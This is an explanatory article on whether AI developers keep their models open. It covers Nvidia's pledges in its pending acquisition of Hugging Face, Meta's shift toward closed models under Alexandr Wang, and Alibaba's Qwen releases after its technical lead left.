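Ai2, Alibaba and thousands of other developers distribute their models through Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million. Its co-founder and chief executive, Clément Delangue, considered buying Stability AI in 2024, but talks between the two companies did not lead to a deal. In September 2026 he agreed to sell Hugging Face to Nvidia for $12.93 billion.

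Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, citing CNBC, reports that Delangue approached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that summer because Hugging Face needed more resources, scale and visibility. There is no sign that the company was short of cash. According to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia is spending $12.9bn on Hugging Face*, the founders and staff are expected to stay, and Nvidia has set aside up to $1 billion in shares to encourage this. Hugging Face would change owners but keep its leader, as DeepMind did when Google bought it.

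Nvidia made four promises when it announced the deal:

- Hugging Face will remain an open platform for the whole AI industry.
- People will still be able to upload and download the models and data they choose.
- The site will continue to support chips from other companies.
- Nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or run models through it.

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) found the first three promises in Nvidia's filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and traced the fourth to Huang's social media account. Huang also made the fourth promise on the company's official blog, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), so it is more than a personal remark. The promises in the filing may still be a little firmer, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading its investors, but the filing doesn't give Hugging Face's users a contract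 they could enforce.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the first two promises, whoever runs the company. People who download open models need chips to run them, and most use Nvidia's. The promises about rival chips are more likely to cost it sales. Nvidia could weaken these promises without blocking anyone, for instance by making its own chips the default or supporting its new products first. Inside the Suits sensibly proposes checking, a year after the sale, whether a model built for AMD's or Intel's chips can still be uploaded, downloaded and run on equal terms.

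Huang's resignation in November briefly put the promises in doubt. Delangue called it a "really sad day" and said that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. But the resignation lasted only 11 days, nearly as short as Altman's departure from OpenAI, though it had looked more lasting. Nvidia's board voted on 22 November to bring Huang back, five days after Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, had said it would not, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Nvidia announced that his return as chief executive took effect immediately.

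Kress was in charge too briefly to show how a successor would have treated the promises. Since his return, Huang has told lawmakers that open models are important to American leadership in AI, Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Nvidia released several new open models the same week.

The promises haven't been tested, because Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported Delangue's assurance that the changes at Nvidia had not stopped the sale. Jeff Boudier, who runs product and growth at Hugging Face, told a French technology site that the purchase "changes nothing" for users, citing the company's work with Amazon's, Google's and AMD's chips (Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*). He was describing the company before the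 sale, when Nvidia had no power to change how it worked.

Regulators may have more influence over the promises than Huang or Delangue. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. If the department made equal treatment of rival chips a condition of the sale, a court could enforce it, and a future chief executive could not drop it on their own. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too, so how it treats SchedMD's users is a good early indication of how it would treat Hugging Face's.

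### Meta's new head of AI

Meta changed its openness policy even though its founder stayed and it had plenty of money. Mark Zuckerberg had made the company the best-known Western publisher of open-weight models. Llama 2, released in July 2023, was free for commercial use except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which excluded only a few of Meta's largest rivals. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to release its models openly because selling access to them was not its business.

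Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open models was conditional. Three months before his July 2024 letter in favor of open-source AI, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if it came to think that releasing a more capable one was irresponsible. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta held back Behemoth, its largest version.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to lead Meta's AI work. *The New York Times* reported the next month that Wang and other senior staff had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model. At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In November Yann LeCun, who had argued inside Meta for years in favor of open models, announced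 that he would leave to start his own company.

Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. On 10 August it published an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called on the US government to lower the barriers to open models.

Meta was among the world's largest spenders on AI, so a shortage of money can't explain its switch to a closed model. Wang's arrival could explain it, because the reported discussions followed within weeks. But Zuckerberg hired Wang and controls the company's votes, so the decision was ultimately Zuckerberg's. Meta's reasons for giving models away may also have weakened as its spending grew, since it gives up much more by releasing models meant to compete with ChatGPT than by releasing models that are a sideline. Meta still released Muse Glimmer openly after Wang's appointment, but it won't have returned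 to its old policy unless it also publishes its strongest models.

### Qwen without its technical lead

Developers around the world build their own models from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and most visible public representative, announced on social media in early March 2026 that he was stepping down. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, then told staff that the company had accepted Lin's resignation. Zhou Jingren remained head of the laboratory that develops Qwen. Lin did not publicly explain his decision in detail, and his exit doesn't establish that he and Alibaba disagreed about openness.

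Alibaba has continued to publish model weights since Lin left. EconoTimes reported that Qwen3.8-27B became the most-liked model on Hugging Face in September, about a month after its release. While Lin was there, Alibaba kept its largest models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, and restricted commercial use of a few smaller ones. Keeping a flagship model closed after his departure would therefore not be a new restriction.

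Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and developers who adapt an open Qwen model may rent Alibaba's computers to run it. This reason to release open models didn't depend on Lin, and Alibaba, unlike Stability, could pay for new models without charging for the weights. Its 2026 models may still rely a good deal on work his team had begun, so its 2027 releases will be better evidence of how much he mattered.
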